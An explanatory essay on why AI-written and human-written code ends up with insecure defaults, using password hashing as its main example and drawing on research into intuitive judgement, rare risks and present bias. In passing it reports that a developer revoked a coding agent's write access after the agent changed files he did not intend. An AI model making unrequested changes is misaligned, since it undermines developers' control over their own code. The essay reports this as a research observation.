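# Security versus functionality in AI-written code: what the psychology of judgement predicts about insecure defaults

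## Insecure defaults and the three points where they arise

A program is functional if it does what its users need, and secure if an attacker cannot use it to harm them. Developers often write programs that are functional but insecure. A common explanation from the psychology of judgement is that nothing in the task draws developers' attention to security, the harm is unlikely and a long way off, and they settle for code that runs because they are thinking quickly and intuitively (Type 1 processing) rather than slowly and with effort (Type 2).

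AI coding assistants complicate this explanation. They use large language models to write code from a description in ordinary language, so the developer no longer types the insecure line. The developer asks for code, a model writes it, and the developer decides whether to keep it. A theory about human judgement obviously applies to the developer's request and decision, but it is much less clear how it applies to the model's writing of the code.

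### Why one kind of failure shows and the other does not

A functional requirement names something the software must do, such as creating an account from a name, an email address and a password. A security requirement limits how the software may do it, to protect something of value. Rauf, Petre and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Case for Adaptive Security Interventions* that security requirements may be explicit, in the specification, or implicit, in the developer's habits and mindset. A client who orders a registration form does not want the passwords to leak, but may well never write that down.

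Code that fails to meet a security requirement usually contains a vulnerability. The glossary entry for *vulnerability* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects more than a dozen definitions, and most of them amount to a weakness in a system that someone could exploit or trigger. By those definitions, a vulnerability exists from the day the code goes live, even if no one ever exploits it.

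To meet a functional requirement, the software has to do the right thing when a user does the expected thing, and the developer can check that by doing the expected thing. If the form saves nothing, the first try shows it. To meet a security requirement, the software has to avoid some outcome whatever anybody does, including people who behave as no honest user would. Tests made up of honest registrations and honest logins never touch that. MITRE's *CWE-256*, the entry on plain-text passwords in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, includes a few lines of Java that read a password from a configuration file and connect to a database. The code "will run successfully", and anyone who can read the file has the password. (MITRE also rates automated scanning of source code as highly effective against this weakness, so the flaw is hidden only from people who run the program without examining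 its code.)

### The registration form

Take a developer who asks an assistant to "build a registration form". The code that comes back displays three fields, checks the email address, refuses duplicates and ends in a line like this:

```
save_user(name, email, password)
```

The code stores each user's password in plain text, but it passes every functional test. When the developer fills in the form, a row appears in the database. The new user can then log in, and logging in with a wrong password fails.

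In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) asked 21 computer science students and 80 freelance developers to finish the registration feature of a university social network. Some were told to use AI or to store passwords securely, and others were not. The researchers counted a solution as functional if the user's data reached the database, so a solution that stored passwords in plain text could pass as easily as a secure one.

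If a site stores passwords in plain text, anyone who gets hold of the table through a stolen backup, a dishonest employee or a flaw elsewhere on the site has every password at once. They can also get into other accounts where people used the same password.

Hashing lets a site check passwords without storing them. A hash function turns an input into a string of fixed length, always the same string for the same input, and a good one is impractical to reverse. The site stores the hash, and at login it hashes what the user typed and compares the two strings.

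A thief can still guess passwords by hashing likely ones and looking for the results in the stolen table. This takes little computation with plain hashing, because users with the same password have the same hash, so hashing a guess once tests it against every user. The thief can even hash common passwords years in advance. A salt prevents both shortcuts. It is a random value, different for each user, that the site mixes into the password before hashing and stores beside the result. It does not have to be secret. As ACCU's *Password Hashing* explains, different salts give even identical passwords different hashes, so hashes prepared in advance are useless.

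To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose the table has 100,000 users and the thief has a list of 10 million likely passwords.

- Without salts, 10 million hash computations test the whole list against every user.
- With salts, the thief has to start again for each user, which takes up to 10 million × 100,000, or 10¹², computations.
- Password hashing schemes also have a cost factor, which makes each hash slow on purpose. If each takes 10,000 times the work, the total rises to 10¹⁶. An honest login pays the extra cost once, typically a fraction of a second.

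NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* make salting and hashing mandatory, with a salt of at least 32 bits and a cost factor as high as the site can bear. The choice of function matters too: a password-storage draft from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, rules out SHA-256 on its own because its designers built it for speed. The better version of the example needs one more line and a change to the old one:

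```
salt = random_bytes(16)
save_user(name, email, salt, slow_hash(password, salt, cost))
```

The two versions look the same on screen, provided the login code uses the right comparison for each. Their security is a matter of degree, and Yardim and colleagues scored each solution from 0 to 7, with points for hashing, salting, the length of the hash and the salt, a random salt, repeated hashing and a function that also uses a lot of memory. Plain text scores 0. Eight of the 80 freelancers used Base64, an encoding that anyone can undo, in their final submissions. MITRE lists the effectiveness of Base64 as a protection for passwords as "None".

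### Defaults, bugs, shortcuts and backdoors

An insecure default is an insecure choice that ends up in the code when nobody asked for security. Yardim and colleagues use the term this way for plain-text storage and outdated hash functions. The term also has a narrower meaning in security. MITRE's *CWE-1188* covers settings that a product ships with and that an installer or administrator should change, such as a factory password on a router. An insecure choice inside a function such as `save_user` is different because no installation manual lists it as something to change.

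Insecure defaults also occur outside password handling. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) watched 14 professional developers work with Gemini CLI, Google's terminal-based assistant. One task was to write an endpoint for updating a user's profile. In one session, the assistant's endpoint updated profiles as the developer had asked, but it took the user's identity from the incoming request instead of the login session, so any user could edit anyone else's profile by sending a different ID number.

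An ordinary bug makes code depart from what its author intended, as when the form rejects a valid email address that contains a plus sign. Plain-text storage is not a bug in this sense, because nobody had any intention about how the data should be stored. Some flaws, however, can be both bugs and vulnerabilities. In another task set by Bappy and colleagues, an upload function wrote every file to one shared temporary path, so files crossed between users when several people uploaded at once.

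A developer who takes a deliberate shortcut knows that passwords need hashing and skips it anyway, perhaps to have a demonstration ready by Friday. A planted backdoor is also deliberate, but its purpose is to let someone in. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* defines a backdoor as "an intentionally designed vulnerability that enables access to a computer system", and NIST's *backdoor* entry adds that the way in is undocumented. The same line of code could be an insecure default, a shortcut or a backdoor, and a reviewer looking only at the file may not be able to tell which, because the difference lies in what somebody knew and wanted. Inattention fits as an explanation for the insecure default but explains little about the backdoor, which somebody designed on purpose.

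Real cases can mix the types. In the password study, ChatGPT recommended BCrypt, a slow hash with a built-in salt, to a student identified as SA4. SA4 could not get the library to import, told ChatGPT that adding libraries was impossible, and asked how to hash a password. ChatGPT supplied SHA-256 without a salt, and SA4 pasted it in and scored 2. Giving up BCrypt was more or less a shortcut, but nobody chose to leave out the salt.

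### Request, generation, acceptance

AI-assisted coding has three stages at which security can get in or drop out.

| Stage | Who or what decides | What there is to go on | In the registration example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer | The purpose of the software, its future users, the organisation's rules; no code yet | Asks for a form and does not mention how to store passwords |
| Generation | The model | The request, plus any files and instructions that come with it | Produces the line that saves the password |
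| Acceptance | The developer | The code itself and its behaviour in a trial run; no attack to observe | Tries the form, sees the new row, keeps the code |

The model "decides" only in the sense that its output determines what the code does. It also has less information than the developer. If neither the request nor any accompanying file mentions that the form is for a hospital, the model can at best guess that it is.

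The model can suggest a protection that the request did not mention, and the developer can still leave it out. Yardim and colleagues told a student, labelled A1, to use AI but did not tell the student to think about security. A1 asked ChatGPT about password validation without mentioning security, and the reply included a protection, BCrypt, among the functional suggestions. A1 adopted every suggestion except BCrypt and handed in a working form with a security score of 0. The researchers think A1 read the advice and chose not to follow it, but A1 said in the interview that security had not come to mind. The screen recording is consistent with both explanations.

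A little notation helps to keep the stages separate. Suppose the request does not mention security. Let *g* be the chance that the model's code is insecure, *a* the chance that the developer keeps insecure code unrepaired, and *d* the chance that the developer drops a protection the model did offer. The chance of an insecure default in the finished code is then

*g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × *d*.

Tests that run models without a developer measure only *g*. They leave out the second term, which A1 belongs to. That term would remain even if models never left out a protection.

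Generation and acceptance are harder to separate when an assistant can act on its own, because a developer who lets it write files has in effect accepted some of the code before it is generated. Gemini CLI, for example, can edit files and run commands. One developer in the sessions Bappy and colleagues observed was somewhat alarmed to realise that it could execute scripts on his machine. Another had revoked his own agent's permission to write files after it made changes he did not intend.

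### The transfer argument

A cue is anything in a task or its setting that prompts a person to stop and think deliberately about security. With that term, the case for carrying the psychological explanation over to AI-written code, the transfer argument, has four premises:

1. Developers omit security because nothing cues attention to it and because its costs are rare, delayed or fall on other people.
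2. These conditions hold when developers ask an AI for code.
3. They hold when developers accept its code.
4. They hold for the model itself.

The conclusion is that models will write insecure defaults and developers will accept them.

For premise 1, Rauf and colleagues describe security as a secondary task, meaning that most work can count as finished without it, and they draw on psychological research showing that knowledge alone does not trigger action. The registration form is a good example because the developer finishes it today, while the theft may happen in three years or never, and the users bear most of the damage.

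Premises 2 and 3 have some direct support. By Bappy and colleagues' main count, none of the 14 developers mentioned security in their first prompt (one passage in the paper implies that two did), and only two caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. They had just been interviewed about security, which should have been a strong cue. But the sample was small and the stakes were low. One participant said he was satisfied with the output for the study but would not have been at work, and A1 likewise claimed that in a company the passwords would have been stored securely. Such remarks are easy to make, so it is hard to know how much weight to give them.

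Premise 4 mostly does not apply to a model, which has no deadline, career or fatigue and does not gain by leaving the consequences of a breach to somebody else. One part of the premise might still apply in altered form, because a request that does not mention security gives the model nothing explicit about it to respond to. Even so, models sometimes raise security without being asked. ChatGPT raised BCrypt with A1 in 2023, and it recommended hashing and salting to another student, SA2, whose prompt was not about security either, though SA2 did not use the advice.

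The conclusion can be true even if premise 4 is false. At the generation stage, it requires only that models write insecure code often enough when nobody mentions security, for whatever reason. They might have learned from public code full of plain-text passwords, or their training might have rewarded code for passing functional tests. Either would produce the same `save_user` line without anything resembling a distracted or hurried mind. So a high measured rate of insecure AI code would support the conclusion without supporting premise 4.

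## What dual-process theory claims and what it can predict

The first half of premise 1, that developers omit security because nothing draws their attention to it, rests on dual-process theory. This theory divides human thinking into an intuitive kind and a deliberate kind, and Güss and Powell (2026) still count it among the most influential in cognitive psychology. It is a family of theories, and the relevant one here is the default-interventionist version, in which intuition supplies an answer by default and deliberation sometimes intervenes. Evans and Stanovich (2013) defend this version in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, and Ivory, Towse and colleagues (2026) apply it to programmers in *Software Vulnerabilities as Cognitive Blindspots*.

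### From first answer to final answer

On this account, a judgement goes through up to three steps:

1. An intuitive answer arises, quickly and with little effort, out of habit, association or whatever stands out in the problem.
2. Something may trigger deliberation. Evans and Stanovich think this takes a combination of difficulty, novelty and motivation. If nothing triggers it, the intuitive answer stands.
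3. Deliberation may correct the answer. The person has to hold back the intuitive answer and also find a better one, and can fail at either.

People can't deliberate about everything because deliberation uses working memory, the limited mental workspace in which they hold and manipulate information. They also spend less time rethinking an intuitive answer when they feel sure of it, and Evans and Stanovich note that this happens even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

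Step 3 can go wrong while looking like careful thought, because people can deliberate only to justify an answer they already have. In the Wason selection task, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants have to say which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. About 10% of people get this right. Most choose A alone or A and 3, apparently because the rule mentions those cards, and then defend their choice by appealing to the logic of the task.

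### What separates Type 1 from Type 2

Evans and Stanovich prefer "Type 1" and "Type 2" to the older labels System 1 and System 2, which suggest that the brain has exactly two systems. They define Type 1 processing as autonomous, meaning that once triggered, it runs without needing controlled attention. They define Type 2 processing by its heavy use of working memory and by cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep an imagined situation separate from one's beliefs about the real one. For example, a developer uses this ability when imagining what a thief could do with the user table.

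Other features often go along with these, but they are not part of the definition.

| Feature | Type 1 | Type 2 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Needs little | Needs a lot | Defining |
| Mode of operation | Runs by itself once triggered | Supports "what if" thinking | Defining |
| Speed | Usually fast | Usually slow | Correlate |
| Awareness | Often nonconscious | Often conscious | Correlate |
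| Quality of the answer | Biased more often in laboratory tasks | Correct more often in laboratory tasks | Correlate |

A developer who has hashed passwords for ten years may do it out of habit, which is Type 1 processing with a secure result. Another developer may spend an afternoon working out how the registration form should treat duplicate email addresses. This is Type 2 processing, but it may not involve any thought about how the form stores passwords. So when code is insecure, the theory implies only that the developer did not deliberate about security, not that the work was hasty.

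Evans and Stanovich also expect intuition to do well where practice has taught people useful cues and nobody is trying to exploit their reliance on those cues, and to do badly in other environments. Security meets neither condition, because a working form offers no familiar warning sign and attackers look for whatever developers overlook.

### The bat and the ball

The standard example of an intuitive error is a simple arithmetic problem. Someone buys a bat and a ball for $1.10 altogether, and the bat is a dollar more expensive than the ball. What is the price of the ball?

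For most people, 10 cents comes to mind. Kahneman and Frederick, who first wrote about the problem, put this down to the way $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and ten cents. But if the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20. Writing *b* for the price of the ball in dollars,

*b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2*b* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.05.

The ball costs 5 cents. In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, Frederick (2005) combined this problem with two similar ones to make the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which is supposed to measure how readily people question the first answer that occurs to them. He gave it to 3,428 people, mostly students. A third of them got every problem wrong, and 17% got all three right.

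Frederick had several reasons to think that the wrong answer usually comes first. In the margins of the test papers, people had often crossed out 10 cents next to 5 cents, but never the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had noticed the trap. People also did far better when a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana cost 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is the same, but 37 cents does not split easily into a tempting wrong answer. Many people who miss the bat-and-ball problem therefore probably know enough to solve it.

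### "Does it work?" in place of "is it safe?"

Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, explain a wide range of intuitive errors by attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question answer an easier one instead, often without noticing. With the registration form, the hard question is whether the code is safe to put in front of real users, which the developer can answer only by imagining stolen backups and dishonest colleagues. The much easier question is whether the code works, and the code feels finished to the developer once the new row appears.

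The parallel is imperfect in two ways. Frederick points out that anyone who notices that 10 cents is wrong has nearly solved the problem, whereas a developer who notices the plain-text passwords still has to know about salts and slow hash functions. The second difference seems more serious to me for the theory. The bat-and-ball problem includes an explicit question, but a request for a registration form doesn't mention whether the form should be safe. A developer who takes "is it finished?" to include security but checks only that the form runs is substituting an easy question for a hard one. If the developer never took security to be part of the job, they have answered the question as they understood it.

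### Two developers, one insecure line

Suppose Ana and Ben both hand in a form that ends in `save_user(name, email, password)`. Ana has built login systems and can explain what a salt is for, but she was focused on the email check and didn't think of hashing. Ben learned from tutorials that skipped hashing, and believes the database's own password protects everything in it.

Ana's mistake is an override failure. She has the relevant knowledge but does not apply it, because nothing prompted her to deliberate. Ben's mistake is a knowledge gap, so deliberation would not have helped him. Stanovich, in *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, makes much the same distinction between errors that come from saving mental effort and errors that come from missing "mindware", his term for the learned rules and procedures that good reasoning needs. Ivory and colleagues mean Ana's kind of error when they describe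 vulnerabilities as cognitive blindspots, parts of the code whose security consequences developers systematically overlook, even if they know about the danger in principle.

The code alone doesn't show which error produced it, but we might find out by asking Ana and Ben who could read the passwords if somebody copied the table. Ana would probably see the problem at once and fix it, while Ben would say that the database has a password. Ana already understands hashing, so she needs a cue at the right moment, such as the same question on a checklist. Ben needs a lecture on hashing or a worked example he can follow.

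A cue might still help Ben indirectly by prompting him to look up password storage, but it might also lead him to a method that doesn't protect passwords, such as Base64. A cue might not work on Ana either. Meyer and Frederick (2023), in *The formation and revision of intuitions*, ran 59 studies with 72,310 people, mainly on the bat-and-ball problem, and found that people often kept the wrong answer even when induced to reflect. Many kept it even while looking at simple arithmetic that contradicted it.

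A simple model shows how cues and knowledge depend on each other. Let *p* be the chance that a developer's first answer is already secure, *c* the chance that something triggers deliberation about security, and *k* the chance that deliberation then produces a secure answer. If deliberation never spoils a secure first answer, the chance of secure code is

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *k*.

With invented values, and *p* at 0.1 throughout, the chances come out as follows:

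| | Few cues (*c* = 0.1) | Strong cue (*c* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks the knowledge (*k* = 0.05) | 10% | 13% |
| Has the knowledge (*k* = 0.8) | 17% | 53% |

Knowledge alone adds about 7 percentage points and a cue alone adds about 2, but the two together add more than 40.

### Whether there are two kinds of thinking at all

Keren and Schul objected in 2009 that the features in lists like the one above do not reliably occur together. Melnikoff and Bargh go further in *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), arguing that nobody has shown that consciousness, efficiency, intentionality and controllability correlate in the way the two types require. In their example, the bat-and-ball problem, the thought of 10 cents is uncontrollable, because no known manipulation makes people think of another number first, but it is also intentional, because it arises only in people trying to solve the problem.

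Evans and Stanovich reply that the features need not always occur together, because only the defining features distinguish the two types of processing. In a later exchange, Pennycook and colleagues, including Evans and Stanovich, add that a dual-process theory could rest on a single dichotomy. Melnikoff and Bargh answer that a defining feature is no use for prediction if it correlates with no other features. They also quote passages in which the same researchers still describe Type 1 processing as fast and effortless.

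Melnikoff and Bargh are right about a theory that predicts no correlations, but Evans and Stanovich predict some and have evidence for them. In one set of experiments, people judged whether conclusions followed from premises. They accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions but only 10% of invalid arguments with unbelievable ones. Under time pressure, or while holding something else in memory, people relied more on belief and less on logic. If those conditions had only made the task harder, the answers should have become more random, and both logic and belief should have had less influence.

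Others think that one kind of process, applied with more or less effort, can explain the same results. The commentary *Only One?* (2013) argues that the default-interventionist model ends up much like the single-process model it opposes. This disagreement matters little for insecure code, because the explanation requires only that deliberation about security is optional, takes effort and sometimes changes the answer. On either view, a cue that prompts more effort should help Ana.

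### Intuitions that are already right

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, raises an objection that is more awkward for the account of developers. He reviews experiments in which people answer a problem twice, first under time pressure, a memory load or both, and then with as much time as they like. People whose final answer is right have often given it the first time. If good reasoners got their answers by correcting a bad intuition, their first answers should mostly be wrong. De Neys also cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, in which limiting deliberation lowered accuracy across a range of classic problems only from 62% to 52%. Deliberation does sometimes correct a wrong answer, but De Neys considers this the exception.

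He also sees a logical problem in step 2. If only deliberation can produce the correct answer, how does anyone notice that the intuitive answer conflicts with it before starting to deliberate? Feedback can do the job when something visibly goes wrong, but a developer whose form runs gets no such feedback. De Neys's solution is to let intuition supply both answers, with different strengths. If *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the strengths of two competing intuitions, on a scale from 0 to 1, the person's uncertainty is

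*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|,

and deliberation starts once *U* passes some threshold. Take a threshold of 0.6 and, again with invented numbers, let *I*₁ be the pull towards just saving the password and *I*₂ the pull towards hashing it:

- Ben has 0.9 and 0, so *U* is 0.1. He saves the password and feels sure about it.
- Ana has 0.9 and 0.3, so *U* is 0.4. She has a faint sense that something is missing, but not enough to stop her.
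- If a cue raises Ana's second figure to 0.7, *U* is 0.8, and she stops to think.
- A developer who has hashed passwords for years has 0.3 and 0.95, so *U* is 0.35. This developer hashes the password without deliberating.

Evans and Stanovich can accept the last case, since they count rules that people have practised until they are automatic as Type 1 processing. But it changes what the theory implies for experts, because in the earlier model enough practice raises *p*, the chance that the first answer is secure. If *p* rises to 0.6, a knowledgeable developer with few cues writes secure code 63% of the time in that model, instead of 17%.

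### Explaining any result afterwards

This flexibility invites the complaint that the theory can explain any result after the fact. If a developer misses a flaw, the explanation can be Type 1 processing, and if she catches it, Type 2 or well-practised Type 1. If she misses it despite a warning, the explanation can be that the warning was too weak or that she talked herself out of it. De Neys admits a version of the problem: no number of seconds or amount of memory load marks the point where intuition ends, so an experimenter can never quite prove that a participant did not deliberate. Similarly, if a "cue" is defined as whatever makes people think about security, the claim that cues make people think about security is true by definition.

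Evans and Stanovich's best answer is that the theory has predicted specific exceptions. People of higher cognitive ability are less swayed than others by whether a conclusion is believable, but only when the experimenter tells them to reason logically. The table for Ana and Ben shows the same pattern, in which ability or knowledge has little effect until something prompts its use. To make such predictions about code, researchers must define in advance what counts as a cue, and measure knowledge and reflectiveness separately from the code people write.

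### Predictions that could fail

1. **Cues should help people who have the knowledge.** They should help people without it much less. The theory would be in trouble if a cue did nothing for knowledgeable developers, or helped everyone equally. The wording of the cue matters, because "store the passwords securely" also adds a requirement to the job, and better code might show only that developers follow instructions. A question such as "who will be able to read this table?" makes for a cleaner test. The researcher should also leave any quiz about hashing until after the coding, since the quiz is itself a cue.

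2. **Reflective people should miss fewer flaws.** Among developers with equal knowledge, those with higher CRT scores should more often stop and question code that runs. If a large study found no relation, that would count against the theory. A positive result would be harder to read, because Frederick himself presents the CRT as a measure of one type of cognitive ability, and able people may find more flaws for other reasons. *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* argues that the test captures a tendency to save mental effort that intelligence tests miss, so a study that measured both could separate the two explanations.

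3. **Expertise without a cue should help little.** Ivory and colleagues put this strongly when they registered their hypotheses before testing programmers: neither experience nor security knowledge would make any difference to finding blindspots. A small study can easily find no difference where there is one, so this prediction needs a large sample before a null result means much. It is also where De Neys's account parts company with the simpler one. If he is right, developers who have merely read about hashing should forget it without a cue, while those who have stored passwords securely many times should do it anyway.

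## Why rare risks lose to immediate goals

A developer can notice that a form stores passwords in plain text, think about it, and still leave it that way. The developer had the cue, so the explanation has to be the second half of premise 1, that the harm from insecure code is rare, delayed or falls on other people. Psychologists and economists have studied these properties separately, and their explanations lead to different predictions about what would change a developer's mind.

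### Rare events that people never see

People learn about a risk either from a description, such as a leaflet listing the odds of a side effect, or from their own experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested whether this difference affects people's choices. They asked 100 students in Haifa to choose between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two buttons, and each click on a button drew one outcome at random. They could click as many times as they liked for free before choosing which button to play for real money.

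One pair of options is much like the decision about hashing. The student could lose 3 points for certain, which corresponds to doing the extra work now, or take a 10% chance of losing 32 points and otherwise lose nothing. The sure loss is slightly smaller on average (3 points against 3.2). Of the students who read the description, 64% chose the sure loss, compared with only 28% of those who learned by clicking.

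The students who read the odds behaved roughly as prospect theory predicts. In this theory, published by Kahneman and Tversky in 1979, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight, and they give small probabilities too much weight. If losses count in proportion to their size, a person should prefer the sure loss here if they give the 10% chance a weight above 3/32, or about 0.094. The students who clicked mostly chose as if their weight was lower than that.

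This was largely because the students had seen too few outcomes. The median student clicked only 15 times per problem, across both buttons. In the problem above, 12 of the 25 students who clicked saw the big loss less often than its probability implied. All 12 took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13.

If an event has probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of never meeting it in *n* tries is

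(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each insecure form has a 1% chance of a breach, a developer who ships 50 of them has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, chance that none is ever breached. About six in ten of these developers could truthfully say that storing passwords in plain text has never caused them any trouble. It would take about 300 forms to bring that chance down to 5%. These figures assume that developers hear about every breach. If they hear about only one in five, the chance that they hear of none after 50 forms rises to (1 − 0.002)⁵⁰, or about 90%.

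Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that this kind of sampling error explains the whole difference between decisions from description and decisions from experience. On their account, people correctly judge what they have seen but haven't seen enough. Barron and Ursino (2013) set out to answer this objection in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) provides the best evidence on this, pooling more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. Sampling error was the largest cause of the gap. In 36% of trials, people stopped before they had seen every possible outcome, and in those trials they chose the option with the better average so far about 89% of the time. But even in trials where people had seen outcomes at close to their true frequencies,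 the gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data to check.

Recency is one possible explanation for the remainder, because a rare event is unlikely to be among the last few things a person saw. Hertwig and colleagues found that the second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted 59%. Later results are mixed. Of the 21 studies that Wulff and colleagues list, ten found a recency effect, nine found none and two found the opposite.

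The size of the gap also depends on the options. It averages about 10 to 13 percentage points, depending on the measure, and rises to about 20 when one option is completely safe. When both options are risky, it nearly vanishes on one measure and shrinks a lot on the other. The decision to hash passwords falls somewhere in between. The extra work is certain, but a site with hashed passwords can still be broken into in other ways, so 20 points is probably too high an estimate for developers.

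### Which case a developer is in

Developers get both kinds of information. They can read MITRE's catalogue, attend training and follow the news, and they also have their own experience of code that ran without incident.

Descriptions of security risks rarely include a probability. Nobody can tell a developer what share of registration forms with plain-text passwords leak in a given year, so the developer has no stated number to overweight. Their own experience, however, grows with every release. When experimenters give people both a description and repeated feedback, the feedback tends to have more influence after a few rounds. Experience is therefore probably the better model for an established developer, while a newcomer fresh from a security course may be closer to the students who read the odds.

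Hertwig and colleagues have an example that shows why the two groups might argue. Parents who look up a childhood vaccine can read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after it. Their doctor has the same statistic, but has also given the vaccine many times and probably never seen one. A security specialist who reads incident reports all day is in something like the parents' position, and a developer who ships forms is in the doctor's. (The example also shows that experience isn't always the worse guide, since the parents may well be the ones who worry too much.)

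A developer who has built 50 forms without incident may know how to hash a password and may deliberate at length, but will be reasoning from a misleading sample. This mechanism therefore does not fit neatly under either override failures or knowledge gaps. A reminder to think about security should do little for this developer, but experiencing a breach, or a convincing simulation of one, should help. If so, developers who watch somebody steal the passwords from their own test site will protect the next site more often than developers who only read that it could happen. Researchers would have to assign developers to the two groups at random, because those who have lived through a real breach probably also learned about hashing while cleaning it up.

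### Two hours now or three hours later

The harm from an insecure form also comes late. People usually value a later reward less than the same reward today, which economists call discounting. Becker, Fagerholm and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt*, illustrate it with a small experiment that Richard Thaler published in 1981. Students imagined winning $15 and said how much they would want in exchange for waiting. The median answers were $30 for three months, $60 for a year and $100 for three years. With *P* the amount now, *F* the amount later and *t* the delay in years, the implied annual rate is

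ln(*F*/*P*) / *t*,

which comes to 277%, 139% and 63%. A constant interest rate can't produce these answers, because the students were far more impatient about the near future than about the distant one.

Present bias is a particular form of this impatience. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, describe it as preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later, but reversing that preference when both rewards move equally far into the future. The usual model values a series of outcomes *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on as

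*U* = *u*(*x*₀) + β[δ*u*(*x*₁) + δ²*u*(*x*₂) + …].

Here δ is ordinary discounting per period, and β is an extra discount on everything in the future. A person with β = 1 has no present bias.

Suppose that hashing the passwords takes two hours today, and that skipping it creates a 10% chance of a 30-hour clean-up, or three hours of repair on average. With β = 0.6 and, for simplicity, δ = 1, the three later hours feel like 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 hours. That is less than two, so the developer skips the hashing. If the hashing is planned for next week instead, the developer discounts both tasks, to 1.2 hours for the hashing and 1.8 for the repair, and sincerely plans to do the hashing. When next week comes, the hashing feels like two hours again and the repair still feels like 1.8, so the developer skips it again.

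A β of 0.6 is rather low. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang) estimates an average of 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards, with effort somewhere between money and consumption. At 0.75, the three hours of repair feel like 2.25, so the developer spends the two hours on hashing now. Present bias changes this decision only if the expected repair time is between 1 and 1/β times the hashing time. For a β of 0.75 and two hours of hashing, that means an expected repair of between 2 and 2.67 hours. So present bias can change a close decision, but it can't explain why someone would refuse ten minutes of work that saves five expected hours.

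Present bias is much better at explaining delay. A developer who doesn't hash the passwords today may only be choosing to leave them in plain text until tomorrow. Spread over three years, three expected hours of repair come to about ten seconds a day, so waiting one more day adds very little expected work. Even at β = 0.938, two hours of work tomorrow feel like 1.88 hours, about seven minutes less than doing it now. If the developer wrongly believes that they will do the work tomorrow, the delay can repeat indefinitely. Economists, notably O'Donoghue and Rabin, call people who make this mistake naive about their own present bias.

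Some evidence about software developers comes from two surveys, though they concern maintenance and not security. Becker and colleagues surveyed 33 developers at two Greek companies, and Fagerholm, Becker and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering*, repeated the survey with 129 professionals and students in six countries. Participants imagined being ahead of schedule with a week to spare. They could spend five days either building a feature planned for the next iteration or integrating a library with a 60% chance of saving work over the rest of the project. They then gave the smallest saving that would make them prefer the library.

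Someone who went only by expected value would ask for 5/0.6, or about 8.3 days, however long the project was. Answers ranged from 1 day to 700, and people typically wanted more for longer projects. Fagerholm and colleagues take this as evidence of discounting. But a library also has more time to save work in a ten-year project than in a one-year project, so participants may have asked for more because they expected it to save more. The survey also never set both options in the future, so it couldn't detect the reversal of preference that distinguishes present bias from plain impatience.

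Participants who had been responsible for more areas of software work, such as testing, maintenance and project management, discounted future outcomes less. Age, training and years of experience made no detectable difference. Fagerholm and colleagues speculate that people who have worked in several roles find distant consequences easier to picture. That's plausible, but they tested several background factors and found a link only for this one, with a *p*-value of about 0.02, so the result should be replicated.

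The clearest prediction for security work is that developers with present bias will agree today to a rule that makes them hash passwords next month, even if they wouldn't do the hashing this afternoon. Developers who don't care about the passwords should refuse both the rule and the immediate work. Agreeing to the rule a few hours ahead may be enough, since Imai and colleagues mention a 2018 experiment by Augenblick in which a delay that short substantially reduced present bias.

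### Optimism, availability and good enough

Optimism bias is the tendency to think that bad things are less likely to happen to oneself than to similar people. In the standard early study, from 1980, Neil Weinstein asked college students to compare their chances of various life events with those of their classmates, and they tended to rate their own risk of the bad ones as lower. Harris and Hahn objected in 2011 that when an event is rare, most people can be right to think their risk is below average. If one site in 20 has a badly exposed backup and carries nearly all of the risk, the owners of the other 19 are correct to call themselves safer than average. So to show that a developer is too optimistic, researchers have to compare the developer's estimate with the actual state of the code.

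If optimism matters, developers should judge a flaw to be less dangerous in their own code than in identical code written by someone else. Fagerholm and colleagues cite a study with a similar finding, that developers were more likely to recommend fixing other people's code than their own. Optimism may explain the difference, but developers also make more work for themselves when they recommend fixing their own code.

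Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1973 that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut known as availability. In one of their experiments, most people thought that the letter K was more common at the start of English words than in third position, apparently because it's easier to think of words by their first letter. Schwarz and colleagues later separated the effect of ease from the effect of the number of examples. People who had to recall twelve times they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall six, presumably because twelve examples were hard to recall.

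Availability could make developers either more or less careful. A widely reported password leak should make them more careful for a while, even if it happened at an unrelated company, but the effect should fade as the news coverage does. A year without such reports may make them careless about risks that haven't changed. This differs from the clicking experiments, where only the student's own draws counted.

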